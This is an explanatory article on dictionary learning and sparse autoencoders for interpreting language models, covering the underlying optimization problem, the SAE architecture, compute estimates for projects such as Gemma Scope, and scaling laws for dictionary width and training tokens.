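# Dictionary learning algorithms and the cost of interpreting frontier AI models

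## Dictionary learning and how it came to be used on language models

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that take a large collection of signals, such as small patches of photographs, and search for a set of building blocks from which each signal can be rebuilt using only a few blocks. Researchers call the blocks atoms and the whole set a dictionary. The field developed within signal processing between the 1990s and the 2010s, mostly around images, where a good dictionary helps to remove noise or fill in missing pixels. Since 2023, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have used a simplified form of dictionary learning, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the numbers inside a model into parts that a person can read. Doing this for a large model takes a great deal of computing, so the older work on fast algorithms has become relevant again.

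### The problem and a small example

Put the signals side by side as the columns of a matrix Y. There are T columns, and each holds d numbers. The dictionary D has d rows and m columns, and each column is an atom of length one. A third matrix, X, has m rows and T columns; each of its columns is the code for one signal, a list of how much of every atom goes into it. Dictionary learning looks for the D and X that solve

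min ‖Y − DX‖², with at most k nonzero entries in each column of X.

The double bars stand for the sum of squared entries, so the expression measures the total reconstruction error. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this form for language models, with m larger than d. Such a dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the signals have dimensions.

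Suppose each signal is a point in the plane and the dictionary has three atoms: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The point (3, 4) is exactly 5a₃. Without a₃ it would need two atoms, 3a₁ + 4a₂, so the extra atom makes the code shorter. For the point (3, 1), the best code with k = 1 is 3a₁, which leaves a squared error of 1. With k = 2 the error can be zero, but several codes achieve this, including 3a₁ + a₂, 2.25a₁ + 1.25a₃ and 5a₃ − 3a₂. The reconstruction error is the same for all of them, so it can't be used to determine which one reflects how the signal came about. The same problem occurs in any number of dimensions d once k reaches d, because any d linearly independent atoms can reconstruct every signal exactly. It may be possible to tell which atoms produced the signal, but only if k is smaller than d.

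### Why the problem is hard

When the dictionary is already known, the remaining problem is sparse coding, which means finding the few atoms and their weights that reconstruct a given signal. Once the atoms are chosen, ordinary least squares gives the weights. Choosing the atoms is the hard part. The toy dictionary with k = 1 offers three choices. In *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) describe a typical image problem with a dictionary of 200 atoms, of which each patch uses about ten. That allows about 2 × 10¹⁶ different sets of atoms for every patch.

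Natarajan proved in 1995 that choosing the best atoms for a signal is NP-hard, so nearly all computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) describes an exception in its account of wavelets. If all the atoms are at right angles to one another, the best code comes from taking the inner product of the signal with every atom, keeping the k largest in magnitude and setting the rest to zero. But an overcomplete dictionary has more than d atoms in d dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles.

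Atoms that are nearly at right angles still help. Valentin and colleagues cite a result guaranteeing that standard algorithms recover the true code whenever k < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest absolute inner product between any two different atoms. In the toy dictionary μ is 0.8, between a₂ and a₃, so the guarantee covers only k = 1, which is consistent with the three rival codes for (3, 1). With 2,304 dimensions, the width of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, atoms spread out as evenly as possible would extend the guarantee to about 24 active atoms. Learned dictionaries are far less evenly spread, and in practice people run these algorithms without any guarantee.

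All this assumes that the dictionary D is known, but dictionary learning has to find D as well. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that finding the dictionary with the sparsest exact codes is NP-hard even when m equals d. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even come within a large factor of the best sparsity. These results concern the worst case, which language model activations may not be, but they explain why nobody tries to solve the problem exactly.

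Reordering the atoms or flipping an atom's sign doesn't change the reconstruction if the weights are changed to match, so even three atoms have 48 equivalent arrangements. The error is also not convex in the dictionary D and the weights X together, so an algorithm that only takes steps that reduce the error can get stuck in a poor solution.

### Alternating between codes and atoms

Each unknown is much easier to find once the other is fixed, so nearly every classical algorithm alternates between two steps. The first, sparse coding, holds D fixed and computes codes for the signals. The second, the dictionary update, uses those codes to change the atoms so that they reconstruct the data better. The algorithm then repeats both steps.

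This example shows one round on four points, (2, 0), (0, 3), (3, 4) and (6, 8), with k = 1. The algorithm starts with a₁ and a₂ as before but with a poor third atom, (0.8, 0.6). Sparse coding assigns (2, 0) to a₁ and (0, 3) to a₂ with no error. It assigns the other two points to the third atom, with weights 4.8 and 9.6, which leaves a total squared error of 9.8. The dictionary update then refits the third atom to those two points by least squares and rescales it to length one, which gives (0.6, 0.8). The next coding step finds weights of 5 and 10, and the error is zero. Real data never fit this exactly. Mairal and colleagues warn that such methods are guaranteed at best to reach a stationary point, where small changes no longer reduce the error, though they also report that alternation is very reliable on images.

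Dictionary learning dates from 1996, when Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained 192 atoms on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. They solved for the code of each patch and adjusted the atoms after every hundred patches. Most of the atoms became small oriented edges, similar to the patterns that cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. In 1999 Engan and colleagues introduced the method of optimal directions, which refits all atoms at once by least squares, and in 2006 Aharon and colleagues introduced K-SVD, which refits one atom at a time together with its weights. Both methods go through the entire training set in every round. The online method of Mairal and colleagues instead updates the dictionary after each signal or small batch, so it can handle millions of signals. Yun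 and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a language model in 2021. In the autumn of 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) presented sparse autoencoders for small language models within weeks of each other. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues) had surveyed 138 studies.

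### What there is to decompose in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes it through L layers. A layer typically has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Each part takes the token's running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to that vector. An activation is the d numbers in the residual stream for one token at one layer.

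In a language model, the signals are activations. Recording the residual stream at one layer while the model processes a billion tokens produces a matrix Y with a billion columns, and each layer has its own matrix. Researchers can also record what attention or the MLP adds, which isolates the contribution of one component, but the residual stream is a popular choice, partly because of cost. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they note that the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer and therefore cheaper to work with.

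Most of the individual numbers do not have a single meaning, as people found when they tried to read them. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron (one of the numbers inside the MLP) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Individual numbers in the residual stream are even less likely to have a single meaning, because nothing in the architecture ties a concept to one coordinate.

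The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a model represents each feature, meaning a concept the model uses, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles. According to the hypothesis, models use these directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, because an active feature looks like faint activity in the features whose directions overlap with its own. If each feature is rarely active, interference is also rare, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs it.

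Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, deliberately produced the effect by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. A purely linear network never did so, because overlapping storage depends on a nonlinear step that filters out faint interference. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far this carries over to real models.

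If the hypothesis holds, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a set of more than d, and finding those directions is exactly the mathematical problem of dictionary learning with m greater than d. The hypothesis does not determine how much greater m has to be.

There is some direct evidence that dictionary learning finds atoms that can be described in words. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each atom and then predict from the description where the atom would be active. The predictions were much more accurate for their atoms than for single coordinates, random directions or the components that standard statistical methods produce. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

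### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network with one hidden layer. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, it consists of two equations:

encoder: z = TopK(E(y − b))

decoder: ŷ = Dz + b

Here y is an activation, b is a learned offset of d numbers, and E is a learned matrix with m rows and d columns. Multiplying by E gives every atom a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is the code z. The decoder matrix D is the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and b by gradient descent to make ‖y − ŷ‖² small.

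The SAEs of 2023 set negative scores to zero (the ReLU function) and, instead of using TopK, added a penalty on the sum of the weights in the code. The penalty produces sparse codes, but it also shrinks every weight towards zero, and the user has to find by trial which penalty gives which number of active atoms. TopK, which Gao and colleagues took from Makhzani and Frey's 2013 work, sets that number directly. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it also reconstructed activations better at equal sparsity, by a margin that grew with the size of the dictionary. Later variants let the number of active atoms vary between tokens. BatchTopK fixes only the total across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that a score must exceed.

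The encoder replaces the sparse coding step of the classical scheme, and gradient steps on the decoder replace the dictionary update. Both happen in the same training step, so training no longer alternates between them.

The encoder is the bolder half of this substitution. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary has 16 million atoms, and with 32 of them active the number of possible sets runs to nearly 200 digits. The encoder replaces a search through all these sets with one matrix product and a sort. Almost the same method solves the problem exactly when all atoms are at right angles, but here they are not. The toy dictionary shows what can go wrong when E holds the three atoms as its rows, the offset is left out, and (3, 4) is encoded with k = 2. The scores are 3, 4 and 5, TopK keeps 4a₂ + 5a₃, and the reconstruction is (3, 8), because a₂ and a₃ overlap and the encoder has counted their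 common part twice. A sparse coding algorithm would have stopped at 5a₃. Training reduces the problem, since E can move away from D and learn to discount typical overlaps, but it cannot remove it, because the encoder computes all the scores at once, before the active atoms are selected. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work on this gap between a shared encoder and separate sparse coding for each input, and add that closing it would not by itself show that the codes are the right ones.

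Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before settling on the SAE, despite its crude encoder, and gave two reasons. An SAE scales easily to very large data sets, and theirs had 8 billion activations. They also worried that classical algorithms might be "too strong", because a model does not solve NP-hard problems when it uses its own activations, so a strong enough algorithm could find features that the model itself cannot access. The scaling argument was sound in 2023, but the worry about strength has always been more of a conjecture. Valentin and colleagues have since rebuilt K-SVD to handle millions of samples with thousands of dimensions, and it scored about the same as SAEs on six measures of dictionary quality. On that evidence, the crude encoder loses little quality, and classical methods are neither too strong nor too slow to use.

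### What sets the cost

For each token, the encoder multiplies an m × d matrix by a vector, which takes m × d multiplications. Over T tokens and L layers, each with its own dictionary, the main term in the total compute is therefore L × T × m × d. Templeton and colleagues likewise report that, for a single layer with d fixed, compute grows with the number of atoms times the number of training steps. The number of active atoms, k, causes much of the difficulty in the theory but barely affects compute, because the encoder scores every atom regardless of how many are active.

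The product T × m × d has grown enormously since the early work on image patches. A typical problem then had 100 pixels per patch, 256 atoms and 100,000 patches, so the product was about 2.6 billion. It was about 200 million times as large for the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, on the only layer of a very small model. The classical algorithms also differ in which step takes longest. Computing the codes takes the most time in the alternating methods that Mairal and colleagues set out to improve, whereas the dictionary update usually takes longest in K-SVD, according to Valentin and colleagues. Speeding up one of these steps may help little with an SAE, which performs neither in its classical form. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, the practical question is which of the factors L, T, m and d most increase the computation, and which of them the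 older algorithms can reduce.

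## What training a dictionary costs, and what published projects spent

The compute needed to train dictionaries grows in proportion to L × T × m × d, but setting a budget also requires the constant factor. For SAEs trained with ordinary matrix arithmetic, that constant is 12, so training takes 12 × L × T × m × d floating-point operations (FLOPs), where each addition or multiplication of two numbers counts as one operation.

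### Six matrix products per token

Multiplying the encoder matrix E by one activation takes dm multiplications and about as many additions, or 2dm FLOPs. Training on one token involves six products of that size. The first two compute the reconstruction, and the other four work out how the squared error would respond to a change in each learned number:

1. E times (y − b) gives every atom its score.
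2. D times the code z gives the reconstruction ŷ.
3. Each entry of the error ŷ − y times each entry of z gives the change to D.
4. The transpose of D times the error gives the change that the code should have had.
5. Each entry of that result times each entry of y − b gives the change to E.
6. The transpose of E times the same result gives the encoder's share of the change to the offset b.

The total is 12dm FLOPs per token, and 12dmT for T tokens. The toy dictionary with three atoms in the plane would need 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 FLOPs per point.

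Gao and colleagues list the same six operations in their account of OpenAI's training code, and point out that only the first has to run in full. The code z has only k nonzero entries, so a program that skips the zeros, called a sparse kernel, can do the other five with very little compute and reduce the total by up to a factor of six. The 12dm figure is the compute required without sparse kernels. It excludes selecting the top k scores, which takes little arithmetic, and updating the weights, which happens only once per batch of several thousand tokens.

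An SAE has 2dm weights, half in E and half in D, so 12dmT works out to six FLOPs per weight per token, the usual rule of thumb for training a language model. Training a dictionary therefore takes about as much compute as training a language model with the same number of parameters on the same number of tokens.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to test the formula on dictionaries trained on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, a dictionary with 131,072 atoms took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, at 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. The peak is about 123 trillion FLOPs per second per chip, so each token took about 5.5 billion FLOPs. For the 9-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, the formula gives 12 × 3,584 × 131,072, or 5.6 billion. The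 match mainly confirms that DeepMind also counted about six products, because engineers calculate utilization from their own count of operations. Such a dictionary was trained on 8 billion tokens, which took about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total.

### Producing the activations

Training the dictionaries also requires running the language model to get the activations. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so only the parameters that the token uses count. One run can supply activations for all L dictionaries because it goes through every layer.

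Running the model adds less compute per dictionary when more dictionaries are trained on the same activations. Running Gemma 2 9B takes about 18 billion FLOPs per token, three times as much as training one dictionary of 131,072 atoms on that token. But Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations and trained hundreds of dictionaries on them, so running the models accounts for about 10²¹ FLOPs, less than 2% of their project's total.

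In small experiments, running the language model takes more compute than training the SAEs. Training six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 atoms and a different sparsity level, costs around one dollar for 200 million tokens, including computing the activations. By the formula, the six SAEs together need 2.7 billion FLOPs per token, while a full pass through the model needs about 5 billion. If all six are trained on the same layer, the pass can stop at that layer, which saves some of the model's compute.

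Researchers can avoid regenerating activations only if they save them or train all the dictionaries at once. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without saving the activations, because they lacked the storage. They filled a buffer with fresh activations, trained on half of it in random order, and then refilled it. They found that the SAE's training steps were fast and that generating activations was slow, as the formula predicts. Running an 8-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as much compute per token as training one of their smaller dictionaries, which have 32,768 atoms. The method needs only one NVIDIA A100 GPU, so a university group can use it, but training a second dictionary of a different width at the same place later means generating the same activations again.

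FLOP counts also understate the cost of recording activations. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, for 3 billion tokens. Ten machines with eight GPUs each needed six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so the job required about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 110 trillion per second per GPU. That is roughly a tenth of the peak speed of the GPUs that usually run such models, whereas DeepMind's SAE training reached half of its chips' peak. Goodfire had already optimized the job by adapting an inference server, software that companies use to answer many users' requests at once. It estimated that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken close to a week.

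### The bill for Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each layer has dictionaries for three sites: the output of attention, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. There are also wider dictionaries at selected layers and a few for other versions of the model. Applying 12dmT to each part, for one level of sparsity, gives these amounts:

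| Part of the suite | Dictionaries | FLOPs for each | FLOPs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 atoms, all layers and sites of Gemma 2 9B | 126 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| 65,536 atoms, all layers and sites of Gemma 2 2B | 78 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| About 1 million atoms, three layers of each model | 6 | 4.6 to 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| Everything else | about 250 | mostly below 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
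| All parts | about 460 | | 1.2 × 10²² |

The calculation assumes the three sites are equally wide, which is only roughly true of attention. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting the different levels of sparsity, which is about five levels per dictionary. Multiplying 1.2 × 10²² by five and adding the compute used to run the models gives about 6.0 × 10²² FLOPs.

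They reported using over 20% of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, its training took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, a fifth of which is 6.3 × 10²². Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives a figure of about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so 15% is about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs. All three numbers are within 10% of each other. The agreement is partly luck, since the formula 12dmT leaves out failed runs and tuning and the five levels are an average, but it shows that the formula is good enough for planning.

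The six dictionaries with a million atoms make up little more than 1% of the suite but used 30% of the compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at five levels of sparsity for each layer and site because nobody knows in advance which level is best, and they note that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. A team that already knew which level it wanted could have covered the same layers and sites with a fifth of the compute.

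The 126 dictionaries in the first row together have about 118 billion weights, thirteen times as many as the model they describe. Training them still took much less compute than training the model, because it used 8 billion tokens rather than 8 trillion. If a dollar buys as many FLOPs as in the six-SAE experiment, the compute for all of Gemma Scope would cost some tens of thousands of dollars, before storage and salaries. This estimate is rough because prices vary a great deal between chips and from year to year.

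### What other projects trained

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a larger suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 atoms. It also includes transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse code, and some dictionaries that span several layers. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of over a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. If a typical dictionary was again trained on 8 billion tokens, training a trillion parameters would take at least 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs without sparse kernels.

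Two suites from Alibaba followed in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, but only in the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 14 NVIDIA H20 GPUs and publicly available text to train dictionaries on Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Their dictionaries cover three sites on every layer of the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they have so far covered only the residual stream of the first nine layers, and they cite the expense of training as a limitation. By the formula, their suite took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a twenty-fifth of the compute for Gemma Scope. At half their peak speed, 14 such GPUs would take almost a month to do this.

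Much less work has been published on the largest open-weight models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presented two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and described them as the first public ones for a model of that size. One was trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics. The release's name, Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, suggests a single layer, number 37. After the Kimi K2 recording, Goodfire also trained an SAE on one layer of that model. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described SAEs for a model with 70 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, also hosts SAEs for OpenAI's smaller open-weight model. Its *GPT-OSS-20B* page offers residual-stream SAEs with about 131,000 atoms, which Andy Arditi released in September 2025.

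In this table a dash stands for a missing figure.

| Source | Model | Layers covered | Atoms per dictionary | Training tokens | Reported cost or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | the middle one | 1, 4 and 34 million | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | one, five-sixths of the way through | up to 16 million | 40 billion for the largest | – |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | all, at three sites | 16,000 to 131,000; 1 million on three layers | 4 to 16 billion | over 20% of GPT-3's training compute |
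| He and colleagues, *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | all, at three sites plus transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 | – | – |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1, 671B | one | – | – | – |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | all, at three sites | 16,000 and 256,000; 1 million on four layers | – | over 1 trillion parameters, 110 petabytes |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | all, residual stream only | 32,000 to 128,000 | – | – |
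| He and colleagues, Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, 1.7B, 4B and 8B | all; first nine only for 8B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 5 to 9 billion | 14 GPUs |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | one | – | 3 billion | 480 GPU-hours, for the activations alone |

### Wide dictionaries or full coverage

The widest dictionaries in the table each cover one layer. The projects that cover every layer of a model use at most about 256,000 atoms at each site in each layer, and their models have at most 35 billion parameters.

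Yet the groups trained similar numbers of atoms. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million across 400 dictionaries, and the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of those 34 million were still alive, meaning that they became active on some input. In their own 16-million-atom dictionary for GPT-4, only 7% were dead, so it had more live atoms than the Claude dictionary, which is about twice its size. Dead atoms take as much compute as live ones, since the encoder scores them too.

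Training one wide dictionary can take as much compute as training an entire suite of narrow ones. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations. If it equals GPT-3's 12,288, the formula gives about 10²³ FLOPs for the 16-million-atom dictionary, more than all of Gemma Scope. Sparse kernels could have reduced this to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, still more than one full set of Gemma Scope dictionaries at a single level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues still did not have enough compute to train the dictionary until the error stopped falling.

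The compute needed to train a dictionary depends on the activation width d, which does not grow in step with a model's parameter count. In *Qwen-Scope*, the 35-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts with d = 2,048, the same as the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so training an atom takes the same compute for either. An atom for the dense 27-billion-parameter model, where d is 5,120, takes two and a half times as much. Kimi K2 has over a hundred times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, but its activations are only twice as wide. Training a dictionary for it with 131,072 atoms on Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would take 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a fifth of what it took to produce the activations. A narrow dictionary for one layer is therefore feasible even at a trillion parameters, but covering a very large model takes far more compute when it has many layers and each needs a wide dictionary.

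A wide dictionary can include rare concepts that a narrow one misses. Full coverage of a model's layers lets researchers trace how an atom in one layer influences atoms in later layers, and Lieberum and colleagues built their suite largely for this purpose. McDougall and colleagues had the same goal and increased both width and coverage. From the first suite to the second, the product L × m × d for the widest full set of dictionaries more than quadrupled.

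Training a million-atom dictionary on the residual stream at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, using 16 billion tokens and one level of sparsity, would take 3 × 10²² FLOPs. That is half the compute DeepMind used for Gemma Scope, and is within reach of a large laboratory. If each dictionary instead matched the GPT-4 dictionary's 16 million atoms and 40 billion training tokens, the 42 layers would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs without sparse kernels, nearly three times what Google used to train Gemma 2 9B.

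## How many atoms and tokens a large model needs

A language model's design fixes L and d, but researchers choose the number of atoms m and the number of training tokens T. Compute grows with the product of m and T, and nobody knows the right value of either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the width of a dictionary, which researchers choose, from the number of features in the model, which is unknown. The available guidance comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, and from older theorems about how much data dictionary learning requires.

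### The scaling law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of different widths on one layer of GPT-4 until the error stopped falling, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(m, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the squared reconstruction error, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the dictionary is no better than the average. For 32 active atoms the formula simplifies to

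L(m, 32) = 1.49 / m^0.163 + 0.20.

The exponent is small, so halving the first term takes about 70 times as many atoms. The second term does not depend on m at all. These are the errors that the formula gives for two values of k:

| Atoms | Error with k = 32 | Error with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
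| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last two rows go far beyond any dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained. Raising k from 32 to 128 at 131,072 atoms lowers the error more than multiplying the atoms by eight and adds little compute, but it makes the atoms harder to describe. When Gao and colleagues raised k on the small model GPT-2, explanations based on simple text patterns got worse, although the dictionaries got better at matching known concepts, up to a point.

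The constant term surprised the researchers. With enough atoms, even k = 1 gives perfect reconstruction, because there can be an atom close to every possible activation. Yet the formula fitted much worse without the constant term. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, down to pure noise. When they trained dictionaries on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar dimension. The constant term may therefore be a part of the error that shrinks too slowly to detect at the dictionary sizes tested.

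The remaining error makes the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest dictionary, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

Larger language models also need more atoms. At a fixed k, the bigger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error and gained less from each increase in width. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Dictionaries with about 32,000 atoms, 32 of them active, explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

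The GPT-4 formula describes a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, and other layers may behave differently. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of it separately to each of the 68 layers that Gemma Scope covers, using 844 of its dictionaries. The exponent for width peaked near the same relative depth, where it was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value, and was lower in the middle and final layers. In a project that covers every layer, extra atoms should therefore help less at many of them than the GPT-4 formula implies.

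Zaher and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the activations, which lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Any k atoms span a flat region, so using them to approximate a curved surface leaves some error. In the 9-billion-parameter model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the exponent. They then trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces, varying dimension and curvature independently. Dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined the error left at the largest width. The artificial experiment is the cleaner evidence, because most Gemma layers have only two widths to compare and the wider dictionaries had different training budgets.

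### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues studied how low the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, could go for a given amount of compute on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best split between atoms and training steps, the loss approximately followed a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best number of atoms grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Gao and colleagues are wary of this approach because a wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily whether or not its atoms mean anything.

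Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts had an atom. They gave the model a short text naming a concept, took the five most active atoms on the last token, and had the model write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any of the explanations was specifically about the concept. They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and compared the results with how often each word appeared in text similar to the training data.

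Common concepts usually had their own atom and rare ones usually did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own atom when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live atoms. This held for all three dictionary sizes.

The largest Claude dictionary has about 12 million live atoms, so it has an even chance of including a concept that occurs roughly once in 12 million tokens. A village name that occurs once in 100 million tokens is about eight times rarer, so a dictionary would need about 100 million live atoms to have an even chance of including it. If 65% of the atoms die, as in the Claude dictionary, m has to be about 290 million. If only 7% die, as in the GPT-4 dictionary, 108 million is enough. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live atoms.

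A reconstruction can include a concept that has no atom of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that an atom for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Still, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but they found atoms for only about 60% of them. They could not tell whether a concept's chance of getting an atom depends on its frequency in the dictionary's training data or in the language model's, since the two datasets were very similar. If it depends on the dictionary's data, adding text about a rare subject would take much less compute than widening the whole dictionary to get atoms for that subject.

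### Dead atoms and how to prevent them

In the Claude dictionaries, 2% of the atoms were dead at a size of 1 million atoms, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Going from 4 million to 34 million atoms multiplied the compute per token by eight but the number of live atoms by only about four.

The gradient of the reconstruction error reaches an atom only on tokens where it is active. If an atom's score becomes too low to activate it on any token, the atom receives no further corrections and stays dead. In a test on GPT-2 with 2 million atoms, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% died without preventive measures.

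Two changes eliminated most of these deaths. Gao and colleagues start training with each atom's encoder row pointing in the same direction as the atom itself, so that an atom scores highly on the activations it can help to reconstruct. They also add a second training objective for dead atoms, defined as those that have been inactive for 10 million tokens. It trains the highest-scoring dead atoms, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error that the live atoms leave. This gives the dead atoms a gradient again and adds about 10% to the compute. At a death rate of 65%, each live atom takes almost three times as much compute as it would if none died, so preventing most deaths saves far more compute than the second objective adds.

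The 10-million-token window will become a problem in wider dictionaries. Even a perfect atom for the village name would be inactive for an entire window about 90% of the time. The program would then mark it as dead and start training it on unrelated errors. Gao and colleagues note that their method in some sense sets a minimum frequency of one in 10 million tokens, although the small weight on the second objective may let rarer atoms survive. Templeton and colleagues counted dead atoms over a sample of the same length, so some of the 65% they counted as dead may have been rare instead.

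### How many tokens each atom needs

In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens a dictionary needed to converge grew roughly as m^0.65, where m is the number of atoms. The exponent was 0.6 for GPT-2. At 0.65, a dictionary with ten times as many atoms needs about 4.5 times as many tokens.

Gao and colleagues expect this pattern to break. Each token activates k atoms, so the average atom is active on, and learns from, kT/m tokens during training. If T grows only as m^0.65, every tenfold increase in m cuts that average by more than half, and eventually an atom would have almost nothing to learn from. Their largest dictionary was far from that point on average. With 32 atoms active per token, its 40 billion training tokens would give the average atom about 76,000 tokens to learn from, but an atom for a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have had only 4,000.

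The frequency results suggest an exponent of 1. If learning each atom takes a fixed number of examples of its concept, and the rarest concept in a dictionary occurs about once in m tokens, then T has to grow in proportion to m. Templeton and colleagues made this argument but did not test it.

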